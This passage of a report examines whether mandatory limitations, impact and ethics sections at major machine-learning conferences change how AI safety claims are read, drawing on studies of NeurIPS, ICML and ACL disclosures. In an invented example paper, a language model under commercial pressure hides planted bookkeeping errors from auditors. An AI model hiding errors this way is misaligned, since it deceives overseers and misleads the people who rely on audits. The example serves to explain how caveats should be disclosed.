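# Do compulsory limitations and ethics sections change how AI safety claims are read?

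## What limitations and ethics sections are for

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work at a few annual conferences. The main general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Work on language processing goes mostly to ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and to EMNLP, a conference on empirical methods in the same field. Since 2020 these conferences have required or encouraged authors to describe their studies' weaknesses, the ethical problems the work raises and its possible effects on society. Under some of these rules, organisers desk-reject any submission that lacks a required section, meaning they turn it down without sending it to reviewers.

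The rules cover all machine-learning papers, but they matter particularly for AI safety research, because legislators, journalists and company boards act on its findings and seldom read the papers in full. After a few retellings, a result from one model tested under unusual conditions can become a general claim about AI. In principle, a limitations section guards against this by stating the conditions alongside the finding. Whether it works in practice depends on what authors write, what readers take in and what later authors repeat.

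### Terms

An AI safety claim is a statement about how dangerous, controllable or capable an AI system is, presented as relevant to risk. Examples are "This model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent" and "This training method stops models from deceiving users." The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses a narrower category, "frontier" claims. These are published assertions about the safety or controllability of highly capable general-purpose models, or about how well developers have reduced the risks to society, that are likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. The wider definition fits the conference rules better because those rules apply equally to papers on small laboratory models that will never inform regulation.

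A caveat is a stated condition or weakness that narrows what a finding supports. If the testers in the nerve agent example gave the model one attempt per question, saying so is a caveat, because a patient user would make many attempts.

In a limitations section, authors state the weaknesses and scope of their own study. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) is a study that produced exercises to help researchers find and describe such weaknesses. It defines limitations as "drawbacks in the design or execution of research" that may affect the research's findings and claims. It separates limitations from research ethics, which concerns harm to human subjects during a study, and from broader impacts, which concern harm to society afterwards.

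Conferences have also created other disclosures about those two subjects. An impact statement is a passage on the possible social consequences of the research, good and bad; NeurIPS called it a broader impact statement. An ethics statement is a passage on ethical questions raised by how the researchers did the work or how others could use it. A paper checklist is a list of questions on limitations, ethics and reproducibility that authors answer and submit with the paper. A mandate is a venue's rule that a paper must come with such a section or checklist to be accepted.

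These forms of disclosure differ in what they can do for a reader of a safety claim. An impact statement may discuss misuse for a page without mentioning that the experiment covered only one model. Even if the statement is thoughtful and complete, the reader will still think the result applies more broadly than it does.

### One caveat, five places

In an invented paper titled "Language Models Hide Errors from Auditors", researchers give one commercial model 100 simulated bookkeeping jobs, plant an error in each set of accounts, and tell the model to write a report for the auditor. They also warn it, in one sentence of the instructions, that the firm will lose its largest client if the audit finds a problem. The model leaves the error out of 38 reports. When the researchers delete that sentence and rerun the jobs, the model leaves the error out of 3.

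The caveat is that the behaviour depended almost entirely on one sentence in the instructions. The authors could put it in the title ("A Language Model Under Commercial Pressure Hides Errors from Auditors"), where even someone skimming a reference list would see it. They could put it in the abstract, with both numbers, or report the second run in the body, perhaps in a table on page seven. They could write in the limitations section, after the conclusion, that results "may be sensitive to the wording of the prompt", which is true but much vaguer than 38 against 3. Or they could answer "Yes" to the checklist question on limitations and name the section, on a page after the references and appendices. All five options disclose the caveat, but the number of people who will see it falls steeply from the title to the checklist.

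The original title's second fault is that it makes a class-level claim, a statement about "AI" or "language models" in general that rests on tests of particular models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, uses a hypothetical clinical study to illustrate how such claims spread. The researchers test one small model with bare prompts and no tools, and leave its version out of the methods section. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and that sentence enters the citations that regulators and clinicians use. Anyone who reads it there has to open the paper to find the test conditions, and the paper reports only some of them.

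Real safety papers show milder versions of the same thing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how competition affects what companies spend on making their systems safe. The introduction restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors, "not catastrophic risks". The abstract omits this exclusion, though a careful reader might guess the scope from the risks it lists (toxicity, malicious use and misinformation). Someone who reads only the abstract could cite the result in an argument about catastrophic risk without noticing the mistake. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) answers "Yes" to the NeurIPS checklist question on limitations, explaining that it has no separate limitations section but discusses, among other things, the lack of empirical support for some of the harms it describes. The answer does not identify the section containing this substantial caveat.

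### Three steps from author to citing work

A caveat changes how people understand a finding only if three things happen. The authors must include it, and readers must respond by holding the claim less firmly or applying it to fewer cases. Later papers, reports or articles that cite the finding must then repeat the caveat, so that it reaches people who never read the original.

A useful limitations section needs more than a heading. Smith and colleagues cite Lingard and Watling, who distinguish three ways of writing limitations: confessing flaws and begging reviewers for forgiveness, mentioning flaws in order to dismiss them, and reflecting on how the uncertainty affects the findings. The third is the useful one, but the other two are common. Smith and colleagues also draw on a four-part recipe from medicine by Ross and Zaidi, in which authors say where in the study the limitation arose,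 explain how it could affect the results, give the alternatives and why they did not choose them, and describe what they did to reduce the problem. "May be sensitive to the wording of the prompt" would not meet this standard because it leaves out the effect on the results.

Readers can also adjust too much or too little. A reader who dismisses the bookkeeping paper's whole finding as worthless has adjusted too much, because a model that hides errors under commercial pressure is still a problem for any firm facing that pressure.

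Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose that 99% of papers state the relevant caveat, that 20% of readers reach the place where it appears, and that half of those adjust. Take 1,000 readers, each with one paper:

- 990 have a paper that contains the caveat;
- 198 of them reach it;
- 99 adjust.

Compliance with the rule is almost perfect and about nine readers in ten carry on as if the caveat did not exist. Stricter enforcement would barely help: if every last paper complied, the final figure would rise from 99 to 100. If twice as many readers reached the caveat, because it stood somewhere more prominent, the figure would rise to 198. (That assumes the extra readers are as willing to adjust as the ones who already read to the end, which is generous. People who reach a limitations section are probably a careful lot.)

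For the third step, suppose 100 of the 1,000 readers cite the finding, and that they read no more carefully than the rest. About ten of them will have adjusted for the caveat. If half of those ten repeat it, five of the 100 citing works will include it.

Only the first of these invented percentages has a well-measured counterpart. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) found a dedicated limitations section in more than 99% of papers accepted at ACL and EMNLP under the mandate. There is less evidence about reading and repeating, and much of it comes from other fields.

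### The effect of a caveat and the effect of a mandate

People often confuse the question of whether caveats affect readers with the question of whether requiring authors to write caveats affects readers. Answering the second means comparing required caveats with what authors disclose voluntarily.

If 60% of papers in the invented example would state the caveat without a mandate, then 600 of the 1,000 readers would have a paper that contains it, 120 would reach it and 60 would adjust. The mandate raises compliance by 39 percentage points, so 39 more of the 1,000 readers would adjust. This gain assumes that reluctant authors write caveats as informative as those of willing ones. If the compelled caveats are vaguer, and only a quarter of the people who reach them adjust, the gain drops to about 20.

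So caveats could work well while the mandate does little. The mandate could also help by changing how authors think, even if the caveats themselves have little effect on readers. NeurIPS describes its checklist as a way to help authors reflect, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the ACL conferences, advises authors to look at its own checklist early because it is likely to improve how they do the research. An author made to think about the deleted sentence in the bookkeeping study might write a more modest abstract, which would benefit even readers who never open the limitations section. Less helpfully, authors might move a caveat from the introduction to the new section at the back because caveats now go there, and anyone counting limitations sections would see an improvement.

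A study's method determines which of the two questions it can answer. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as reading the same abstract with or without a caveat, so any difference in the outcome beyond chance comes from the condition. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers measure the same thing before and after a change, such as the start of a mandate, and cannot easily separate the effect of the change from that of everything else that happened in those years. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For example, *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims, with an interval from 47.3% to 57.9%.

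Experiments with readers usually test the effect of a caveat, while studies of conferences usually test the effect of requiring one, using before-and-after comparisons. Thaeprasit and colleagues, for example, compare limitations sections from 2020 to 2025, but the subject matter of language research changed about as much as the rules did in that period, which makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate. A conference could in principle isolate it by imposing a requirement on a random half of submissions. This is plausible, since the organisers of NeurIPS already run randomised experiments on their reviewing process, with approval from an ethics board.

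### The rules in 2026

The conferences have quite different requirements. NeurIPS makes its checklist compulsory. Authors answer each of its 16 questions with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. They may answer "No" to the question on limitations, generally without risking rejection for it, so this question does not require them to include a caveat in the paper. The guidance on the first question is more demanding, because authors are expected to state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract "and/or" the introduction. Tsoy's placement would satisfy that.

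ICML requires an impact statement, but authors who see nothing particular to discuss may use a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Its *Research Ethics* page says authors should discuss risks directly tied to their methods, data or application, but need not cover speculative risks comprehensively. ICLR recommends, but does not require, an ethics statement for papers that raise ethical questions. For papers submitted in September 2026, it kept that recommendation and added a compulsory statement on the use of AI in the research.

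ACL and EMNLP take their 2026 submissions through ACL Rolling Review, according to ACL's *Main Conference* page and EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers*. ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects any paper without a section titled "Limitations".

| Conference | Required | Optional | Where it appears | Counts towards the page limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Paper checklist | Limitations section (encouraged); discussion of social impact | Checklist after references and appendices; the rest where authors choose | Checklist no; anything in the main text yes (9 pages) |
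| ICML 2026 | Impact statement | No limitations section requested | End of paper, before references | No (8 pages) |
| ICLR 2026 | No limitations or ethics section | Ethics statement, at most 1 page | End of main text, before references | No (9 pages) |
| ACL and EMNLP 2026 | Limitations section; Responsible NLP checklist | Ethical considerations | Sections after the conclusion, before references; checklist in the submission form | No (8 pages, or 4 for short papers) |

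The page limit matters more than outsiders may think, because authors are short of space in the main text. At NeurIPS, a paragraph on limitations takes space from results. The rules for its separate track on evaluations and datasets make this explicit, since limitations must fit within the nine pages while authors may move broader impact and ethics to an appendix. At the ACL conferences, the limitations section doesn't count toward the page limit, which removes one excuse for a thin one, but it must come at the end. ACL Rolling Review also forbids new experiments, figures or analysis there. The bookkeeping paper would therefore have to report the second run, with its 3 hidden errors, in the body, and could only comment on it under "Limitations".

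Appendices are an even worse place for a caveat, because ICML lets reviewers decide whether to read them and tells authors to keep anything critical to the evaluation in the main body. ICML and NeurIPS also require a plain-language summary of each accepted paper for the general public. That summary may be the only part a journalist reads, and neither conference tells authors in its basic instructions to include a caveat in it.

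None of these rules applies to a report that a company or research institute posts on its own website and never submits to a conference, so any caveats in it are voluntary.

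## Impact statements and checklists at NeurIPS and ICML

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that reviewers expect every paper to discuss its bad effects on society as well as its good ones. NeurIPS took up the idea in early 2020. Its *Call For Papers* for that year required "a statement of the potential broader impact" of the work, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. NeurIPS told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, and to keep the statement in the final version if their paper was accepted. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

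The organisers enforced the rule lightly. They would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and researchers with very theoretical work could write that the discussion was not applicable. Reviewers could also flag a submission for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, rejected four, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic datasets. NeurIPS had more than 9,400 submissions in 2020, so about one in 700 went to the advisers.

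The rule asked only about consequences, so an author could follow it to the letter without stating a single caveat.

### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. The median length was 138 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest had 4,337 words and came from the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Its authors discussed misuse, fairness and energy use at length, and some of them had worked mainly on those questions.

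To find out how many authors had in effect declined to write a statement, the researchers counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They classed 185 statements, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs, including 45 doubtful cases. In some of the doubtful cases, authors implied that the question did not apply to them but then named a real-world application.

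Opt-out rates varied by subfield, from 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation to 2% in applications and 1% in social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS listed AI safety in that last category, along with fairness, accountability and privacy. Authors in the category also wrote the longest statements, averaging 211 words against 117 in theory. People who wrote about safety were therefore probably among the most willing to engage with the requirement, although the category held only 77 papers and some safety researchers surely submitted under other headings.

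It is harder to say how many statements discussed harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted words and found a synonym of "positive" in 90% of statements, a synonym of "negative" in 80% and a synonym of "limitation" in 37%. This is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge, because a sentence about police using a method to track protesters may contain no synonym of "negative". The 37% is still the most useful of these figures for this report. Some authors will have described a weakness in other words, but most statements probably gave readers little idea of when the paper's results would not hold.

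In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 of the same statements and sorted their contents into themes. They looked at how authors described consequences (as good or bad, specific or vague, certain or uncertain), which areas of impact they named and what remedies they suggested. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24% of the sample mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment, 10% interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its outputs) and 6% effects on labour. Some authors left out negative effects, some said there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly.

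Robustness and reliability is the closest of these themes to a caveat. A warning that a model may fail on unfamiliar data helps readers judge how far to trust the result. But an author can also mention robustness to promote the paper's improvements to it, so the 21% figure doesn't measure how common caveats are.

The statements were thin partly because authors had little help and spent little time on them. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe the official guidance as limited, and cite research in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples. In a survey of NeurIPS authors by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

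### The checklist of 2021

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs replaced the statement with a list of yes-or-no questions, modelled partly on a reproducibility checklist NeurIPS had introduced in 2019. Authors had to answer a question about the consequences of their work and another that read "Did you describe the limitations of your work?"

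The change had drawbacks for readers. In 2020 the discussion of social effects had its own section with no page limit. In 2021 it could go anywhere in the main text, but it had to share limited space with the results. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could use the extra page for other material. The template placed the completed checklist after the references in the version reviewers saw. For the published version, the chairs encouraged but did not require authors to include the checklist as an appendix, so some readers of the 2021 papers may never have seen the answers.

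Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied what authors did once the statement was voluntary. They searched all accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and "broader impact", and found a statement in 768 (32.9%). In 2020, about 90% of papers had a statement that was more than an opt-out.

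This before-and-after comparison covers the removal of a mandate rather than its introduction, and it has the usual weakness that other things changed in the same year. NeurIPS had begun to count the discussion towards the page limit and had narrowed the question to negative effects. The two studies also detected statements differently. Liu and colleagues checked for missed statements by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers in which their search had found no statement. They found none. With a sample that small, the search could have missed statements in as many as 22% of those papers (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which would raise the true share to just under half. Even then the fall from 90% is large, so many authors left out a statement that they would have written under the mandate.

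The researchers then closely read a random sample of 231 statements. In 14% of them, authors attributed potential harm to malicious users. One group wrote that people could use their video method "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". In 8%, authors argued that theoretical work has no social effects, as in "as a theoretical work, we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts". Although NeurIPS had asked only about negative effects, 36% discussed positive ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five papers in the sample had put one into practice.

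In 18% of the statements, authors described the conditions under which their model should work and warned about using it elsewhere. A paper on cleaning up noisy images, for example, noted that its method assumes a certain kind of noise, which real images may not have. That caveat would also have fit in a limitations section. Only a third of papers had an impact statement, so caveats of this sort appeared in the statements of about 6% of all papers. Other papers may have included the same information elsewhere, but the study did not measure this.

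### Caveats in the ethics reviews

Liu and colleagues also analysed what happened after reviewers flagged a paper in 2021. They had 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that are not public, so the sample leans towards papers that got through. (The study dates the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds to 2021, but NeurIPS had already claimed that power in its 2020 call.)

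Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing material in six. One reviewer asked for a fuller discussion of limitations, but most concerns were about bias, privacy, surveillance and the origins of data. Authors responded to 56 of the reviews and in every response were open to at least some of the suggestions. The organisers verified the promised changes only for papers accepted conditionally.

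In 12 of those 56 responses, authors defended their work by narrowing its scope. One group wrote that they hoped other researchers would use their model but did not want anyone to put it into production. They stated this substantial caveat in correspondence on the reviewing website, so someone who downloaded the paper would learn of it only if the authors had also added it there.

### The questions on claims and limitations

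The checklist has become more demanding since 2021. Authors must now justify their answers, which was originally optional. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) ends with a recent version of the checklist, with NeurIPS's guidelines printed under each question. Two of the questions are directly relevant to caveats.

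The first question on the NeurIPS checklist is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Besides stating important limitations in one of those two places, authors should match their claims to how far the results are likely to generalise. NeurIPS warns them that answering "No" or "N/A" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". This question helps hurried readers more than any other NeurIPS rule because it covers the part of the paper they read.

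The second question is whether the paper discusses the limitations of the work. "N/A" means that the paper has none. "No" means that it has some and the authors do not discuss them, which is an odd thing to volunteer. The guidelines suggest what to cover:

- strong assumptions, how they might fail in practice and what would follow;
- the scope of the claims, for instance if the authors tested only a few datasets or ran the experiment only a few times;
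- conditions that affect performance, such as poor lighting for a facial recognition system.

An author who followed this advice would write a far more useful section than the minimum answer requires. The guidelines also respond to the fear that reviewers will reject a paper for admitting a weakness. They say it would be worse for reviewers to discover a weakness that the paper had left out, and promise that "Reviewers will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations." The 2021 chairs had gone further and said that reviewers should reward authors for candour, but neither instruction is evidence of what reviewers do.

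### What a "Yes" tells a reader

The checklist Beger and colleagues completed shows what a reader can learn from one. In their paper, which is about capability, they gave three AI models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) coloured-grid puzzles and asked each for the solution and the rule it had used. The models often relied on rules that the puzzle designers had not intended. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, and Claude reached it by sorting the numbers that stood for the colours.

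The authors answered "Yes" to the question on limitations, with the justification "Section 8 describes the limitations." A reader learns from this that the authors believe they have discussed the weaknesses, and where to look, but not what the weaknesses are or whether section 8 includes the most important one. Anyone reading in page order will also have passed section 8 long before reaching the checklist.

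The introduction is much more informative, stating that the study used a single benchmark and only some of the available settings for how long the models reason, and that rating the models' rules took human judgement. Because NeurIPS accepts limitations in the introduction, the authors can fairly answer "Yes" to the question on claims. But the abstract names the benchmark and refers to "AI models" without naming or counting them, so a reader who stops there would not know that the conclusion about AI competence rests on three models.

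Two of their "No" answers are more helpful than this "Yes", because a "No" calls for an explanation and a "Yes" needs only a section number. The two questions were whether the paper includes the instructions given to human participants, and whether it describes risks to them and approval by an ethics board. The authors answered "No" to both and explained that the human results came from an earlier study, which reports those details.

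There is little research on whether checklist answers are accurate. In 21 of the 96 ethics reviews from 2021, reviewers raised matters of policy, such as missing information about ethics approval or a missing discussion of social effects. One reviewer objected that a paper using data from monkeys had "N/A" for the question on ethics-board approval. In the current checklist, that question concerns research on people, so "N/A" may have been correct. These reviews covered papers that someone had already flagged, so they cannot show how often checklist answers are wrong overall.

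Software might make large-scale checks possible. Predoi's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Analysis of results in the ML research field* (2026), tested how well a language model could extract the limitations that authors state, using human annotations of 78 papers for comparison. The model was right every time about whether a paper had a dedicated limitations section. Within those sections, it found 91% of what the annotators had marked, and 71% of what it extracted was correct. For papers without a dedicated section, the figures fell to 71% and 69%, partly because the model counted plans for future work as weaknesses.

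A conference could easily automate a check that a paper has a limitations section. Checking the section's content would be harder, and hardest for papers that spread their limitations through the text, as NeurIPS allows. Predoi did not test whether the authors had listed the right limitations, which would require the software or a human checker to compare the section with the experiments.

### ICML's ready-made sentence

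ICML introduced a checklist first and impact statements second, the reverse of NeurIPS. In 2023, ICML gave authors a list of questions based on the previous year's NeurIPS checklist and asked reviewers to take it into account. One question was whether authors had described the limitations of their work, and ICML referred them to the 2022 paper by Smith and colleagues for guidance. For 2024, ICML made an impact statement compulsory. When it announced that it was setting up an ethics review committee, ICML also promised a "template response" for authors who saw no particular ethical implications.

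The response first describes the paper as "work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning", then gives the sentence quoted earlier about consequences that the authors need not highlight. ICML says authors may use the response verbatim if the implications of their work are already well established in the field, but mildly warns that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. The wording has barely changed. The 2024 and 2025 versions contained a grammatical slip ("none which we feel"), which ICML had corrected by 2026.

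There seems to be no published count of how many authors use ICML's ready-made sentence, although counting them would be easy because the wording is fixed and the papers are public. The share is probably a good deal higher than the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020. NeurIPS offered its exemption mainly for theoretical or very general work and left authors to phrase it themselves, while ICML exempts any paper with familiar implications and supplies the wording.

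A reader learns almost nothing from the sentence, because it would fit nearly any paper at the conference. ICML expects more in some cases. On its *Publication Ethics* page, it tells authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in the impact statement, and it asks for a thoughtful discussion of risks in papers on applications such as weapons. The page includes no similar request about experimental conditions.

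ICML handles limitations through its reviewers instead. In 2024, it asked them on the review form whether authors had adequately addressed the limitations and possible negative effects of their work, and told them that candid authors should be "rewarded rather than punished". A reviewer could therefore ask for a caveat that ICML itself had never required.

### Aims for authors and aims for readers

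The strongest argument for these requirements may have little to do with readers. In early 2021, Prunkl and colleagues grouped the possible benefits of the NeurIPS statement into anticipation, action, reflection and coordination.

Reflection mostly affects authors, who may choose different projects if they have to think about consequences, and the field may come to treat such thinking as a normal part of the job. Anticipation also starts with authors, because they know their methods well enough to foresee uses and technical weaknesses before regulators do. The other two benefits depend on people reading the statements. Policymakers and companies can act on a warning only if it reaches them, and coordination requires people to compare many statements to see where researchers agree about risks.

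Even these readers are looking for consequences. Prunkl and colleagues say that statements could draw attention to technical limitations that would otherwise go unnoticed, much as a caveat does. But none of the four benefits they list is that readers become less confident in a paper's main finding. They also warn that a statement may give readers a false sense of security if authors understate or omit dangers. ICML's ready-made sentence seems open to the same objection, since readers could take it to mean that the authors looked for problems and found none.

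The evidence on authors is mixed. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the requirement said that the thinking was the most valuable part, and 16% of respondents had sought outside help. But an hour is not long to reflect on a project's social effects, and the research is already finished when authors write the statement. Prunkl and colleagues also raise the problem of timing, noting that ethics boards and funders can intervene while a project is still being planned.

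However, asking earlier does not solve everything. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British research funder that had nanoscientists list the risks of their projects when they applied for grants. Very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had involved specialists from other disciplines.

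The drop in impact statements at NeurIPS in 2021 suggests that requiring them for one year had not established a norm of writing them. Ashurst and colleagues point out that one year is a short trial, and the organisers had given authors little guidance on what a good statement looked like.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) urges NeurIPS to reconsider its "long and tedious checklist that does not reach the readers of these papers", and argues that such lists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. The paper did not test the claim about readers. Its evidence is a count of what authors wrote in ethics statements at two music technology conferences, ISMIR and NIME, and in 25 prominent papers on AI music. The claim is plausible because the NeurIPS checklist comes after the references and appendices, but nobody seems to have measured how many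 people read that far.

Their counts are more useful for comparing compulsory statements with voluntary ones.

| Papers | Rule | Number examined | With a statement | Median length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, separate section | 1,898 | 90%, leaving out opt-outs | 138 words | Ashurst and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged, anywhere in the paper | 2,334 | 33% | 113 words (main text only) | Liu and colleagues |
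| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 133 | 28% | 148 words | Barnett and colleagues |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Required | 50 | 98% | Not given | Barnett and colleagues |
| Prominent AI music papers | Varied | 25 | 52% | 147 words | Barnett and colleagues |

At ISMIR few authors used the optional page, but 29 of the 37 who did discussed real ethical implications. At NIME nearly everyone complied, but many wrote a single paragraph that followed the conference's wording and covered little beyond funding and participant recruitment. The mandate may not be to blame, because NIME's instructions ask for funding sources, conflicts of interest and informed consent, and its authors wrote about what they were asked. A conference that wants authors to state the conditions under which a result holds probably has to ask for those conditions specifically.

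In the prominent papers, authors also mostly avoided the awkward subject of copyright infringement. It came up in 13 of the 29 substantive ISMIR statements but in only two of the 25 prominent papers, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of mentioning it. AI developers have a similar interest in how people read safety claims about their own models, so they could well avoid awkward subjects too, though music papers cannot establish that.

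Barnett and colleagues want music conferences to require a separate page for ethics, publish good examples and perhaps collect the statements a week before the paper deadline. NeurIPS tried a separate section in 2020, without the examples or the early deadline, and the median statement was 138 words long. Better guidance might well improve on that.

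## The compulsory limitations section at ACL and EMNLP

The ACL conferences specifically ask authors for a limitations section. EMNLP (2022) introduced the requirement in its first call for papers, with the same placement, page allowance and automatic rejection that ACL Rolling Review applies today. Authors who already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review had to add the section before submitting their papers to the conference. ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022) put the number of direct submissions at more than 4,300, so the rule reached many people at once.

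ACL made the limitations section compulsory for its 2023 conference, and ACL Rolling Review followed in December 2023. In *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*, Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023) asked reviewers not to penalise authors for "seriously thinking through the limitations of their work". They argued that later researchers need the information, and that a community that rewards only the positive side of research adds to hype and damages the whole field's credibility. The second reason concerns how people read the field's claims, which the NeurIPS impact statement was not meant to address.

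The 2023 checklist was less ambitious. It included questions on whether authors had described their limitations and whether the abstract and introduction summarised the main claims, but none on whether the abstract mentioned any limitation. Authors could meet every requirement by writing a frank limitations section at the end of the paper, even if the abstract had no caveats.

### Finding and coding 16,067 sections

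Thaeprasit and colleagues collected 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published from 2020 to 2025. For the years before the mandate, they used an existing dataset of ACL texts. For later papers, they used software that found the section by its heading and extracted it from the PDF. The software found no section in 136 papers from conferences with the mandate, so the researchers checked those by hand. The software had failed on 41 of them. The other 95 lacked the section, though 50 of those discussed limitations under another heading.

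Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before the mandate. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and to 100% by EMNLP 2025. EMNLP 2022 did not fully enforce its rule and accepted 30 papers it should have excluded.

This jump is a change in headings, and the change in caveats may have been much smaller. Before 2022 an author could mention a weakness in the conclusion, where Thaeprasit and colleagues did not look. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a count in which 27% of biomedical papers omit limitations altogether. If most language researchers likewise mentioned some limitations before the mandate, it partly moved existing caveats to the back of the paper.

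The researchers used qualitative coding, which means attaching short labels to passages of text, to find out what the sections contain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, split each section into sentences or clauses, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each piece. The researchers built the initial list of labels from 50 sample sections and from the limitation types in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). This list had 18 types of limitation and seven labels for other material, such as plans for future work. The model could propose new labels, which the researchers added, merged into existing ones or rejected. The final list had 40 types of limitation and ten other labels.

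A label records what kind of limitation the authors mention, but not how much they reveal about it. In the invented bookkeeping study, "may be sensitive to the wording of the prompt" would get the same label, "prompt sensitivity", as a sentence giving the two results, 38 hidden errors and 3.

To test the coding, two or three of the researchers independently labelled 150 papers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.644 among the human coders, which is moderate, and 0.647 when the model was added as another coder. The model therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other.

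Agreement among the human coders varied considerably by label. It was 0.822 for future work, 0.637 for scope limitations (what authors say they left out of the study), and only 0.341 for methodological constraints (weaknesses in the design of a method). Methodological constraints are the second most common type of limitation in the data, and the low agreement makes any trend in them somewhat suspect.

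### More types of limitation in the same space

| Conference | Section required? | Papers with the section | Median length (words) | Types of limitation per section (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | No | Under 10% | 142 | 1.63 |
| EMNLP 2020 | No | Under 10% | 152.5 | 1.90 |
| ACL 2021 | No | Under 10% | 191 | 2.44 |
| EMNLP 2021 | No | Under 10% | 150.5 | 1.70 |
| ACL 2022 | No | Under 10% | 171.5 | 2.47 |
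| EMNLP 2022 | Yes | 97.8% | 138 | 2.49 |
| ACL 2023 | Yes | 98.9% | 138 | 2.89 |
| EMNLP 2023 | Yes | 99.2% | 146 | 2.89 |
| ACL 2024 | Yes | 99.4% | 139 | 2.91 |
| EMNLP 2024 | Yes | 99.9% | 150 | 2.93 |
| ACL 2025 | Yes | 99.6% | 139 | 2.89 |
| EMNLP 2025 | Yes | 100% | 139 | 3.02 |

The median length of the compulsory limitations section has stayed between 138 and 150 words, about as long as the typical NeurIPS impact statement of 2020. The organisers set no length limit in either case, and half the authors wrote about a paragraph or less.

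Authors now fit more types of limitation into that paragraph. Dividing the average length by the average number of types gives about 96 words per type at ACL 2020 and 58 at EMNLP 2025, and some of those words cover other matters. In 58 words an author can name a weakness and perhaps explain it, but has little room for the rest of Ross and Zaidi's four-part recipe.

The rise in the average from 1.63 types of limitation to 3.02 probably exaggerates the change since the mandate. ACL papers had already reached 2.44 in 2021, when the section was voluntary. Part of the later increase may come from the coding, because the model labelled the 2020–2022 sections using the original 18 types and the 2023 sections using 37. It could propose new types from the start, but in the researchers' test it often chose an existing label where people had wanted a new one. The average has barely changed since ACL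 2023.

The types of limitation have changed more clearly. About 30% of sections contained a scope limitation in 2020, and more than 65% did by 2025. Methodological constraints peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply, and scope limitations overtook them almost exactly at EMNLP 2022.

The fastest-growing kind of scope limitation concerns the models that authors tested. Typically, authors say that they used only small models, or only one family of models, and that the findings may not hold for larger ones. This limitation appeared in one section from 2020 and 1,097 from 2025, or 17.5% of that year's total. Its spread helps readers of safety research, because this information is lost when people turn a result on particular models into a general claim about "language models". Many papers without it will not have needed it, because their authors tested a wide range of models or none. Sections that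 limit the findings to certain languages also became more common, rising from none in 2020 to 13% in 2025.

### Why the mandate may not explain the change

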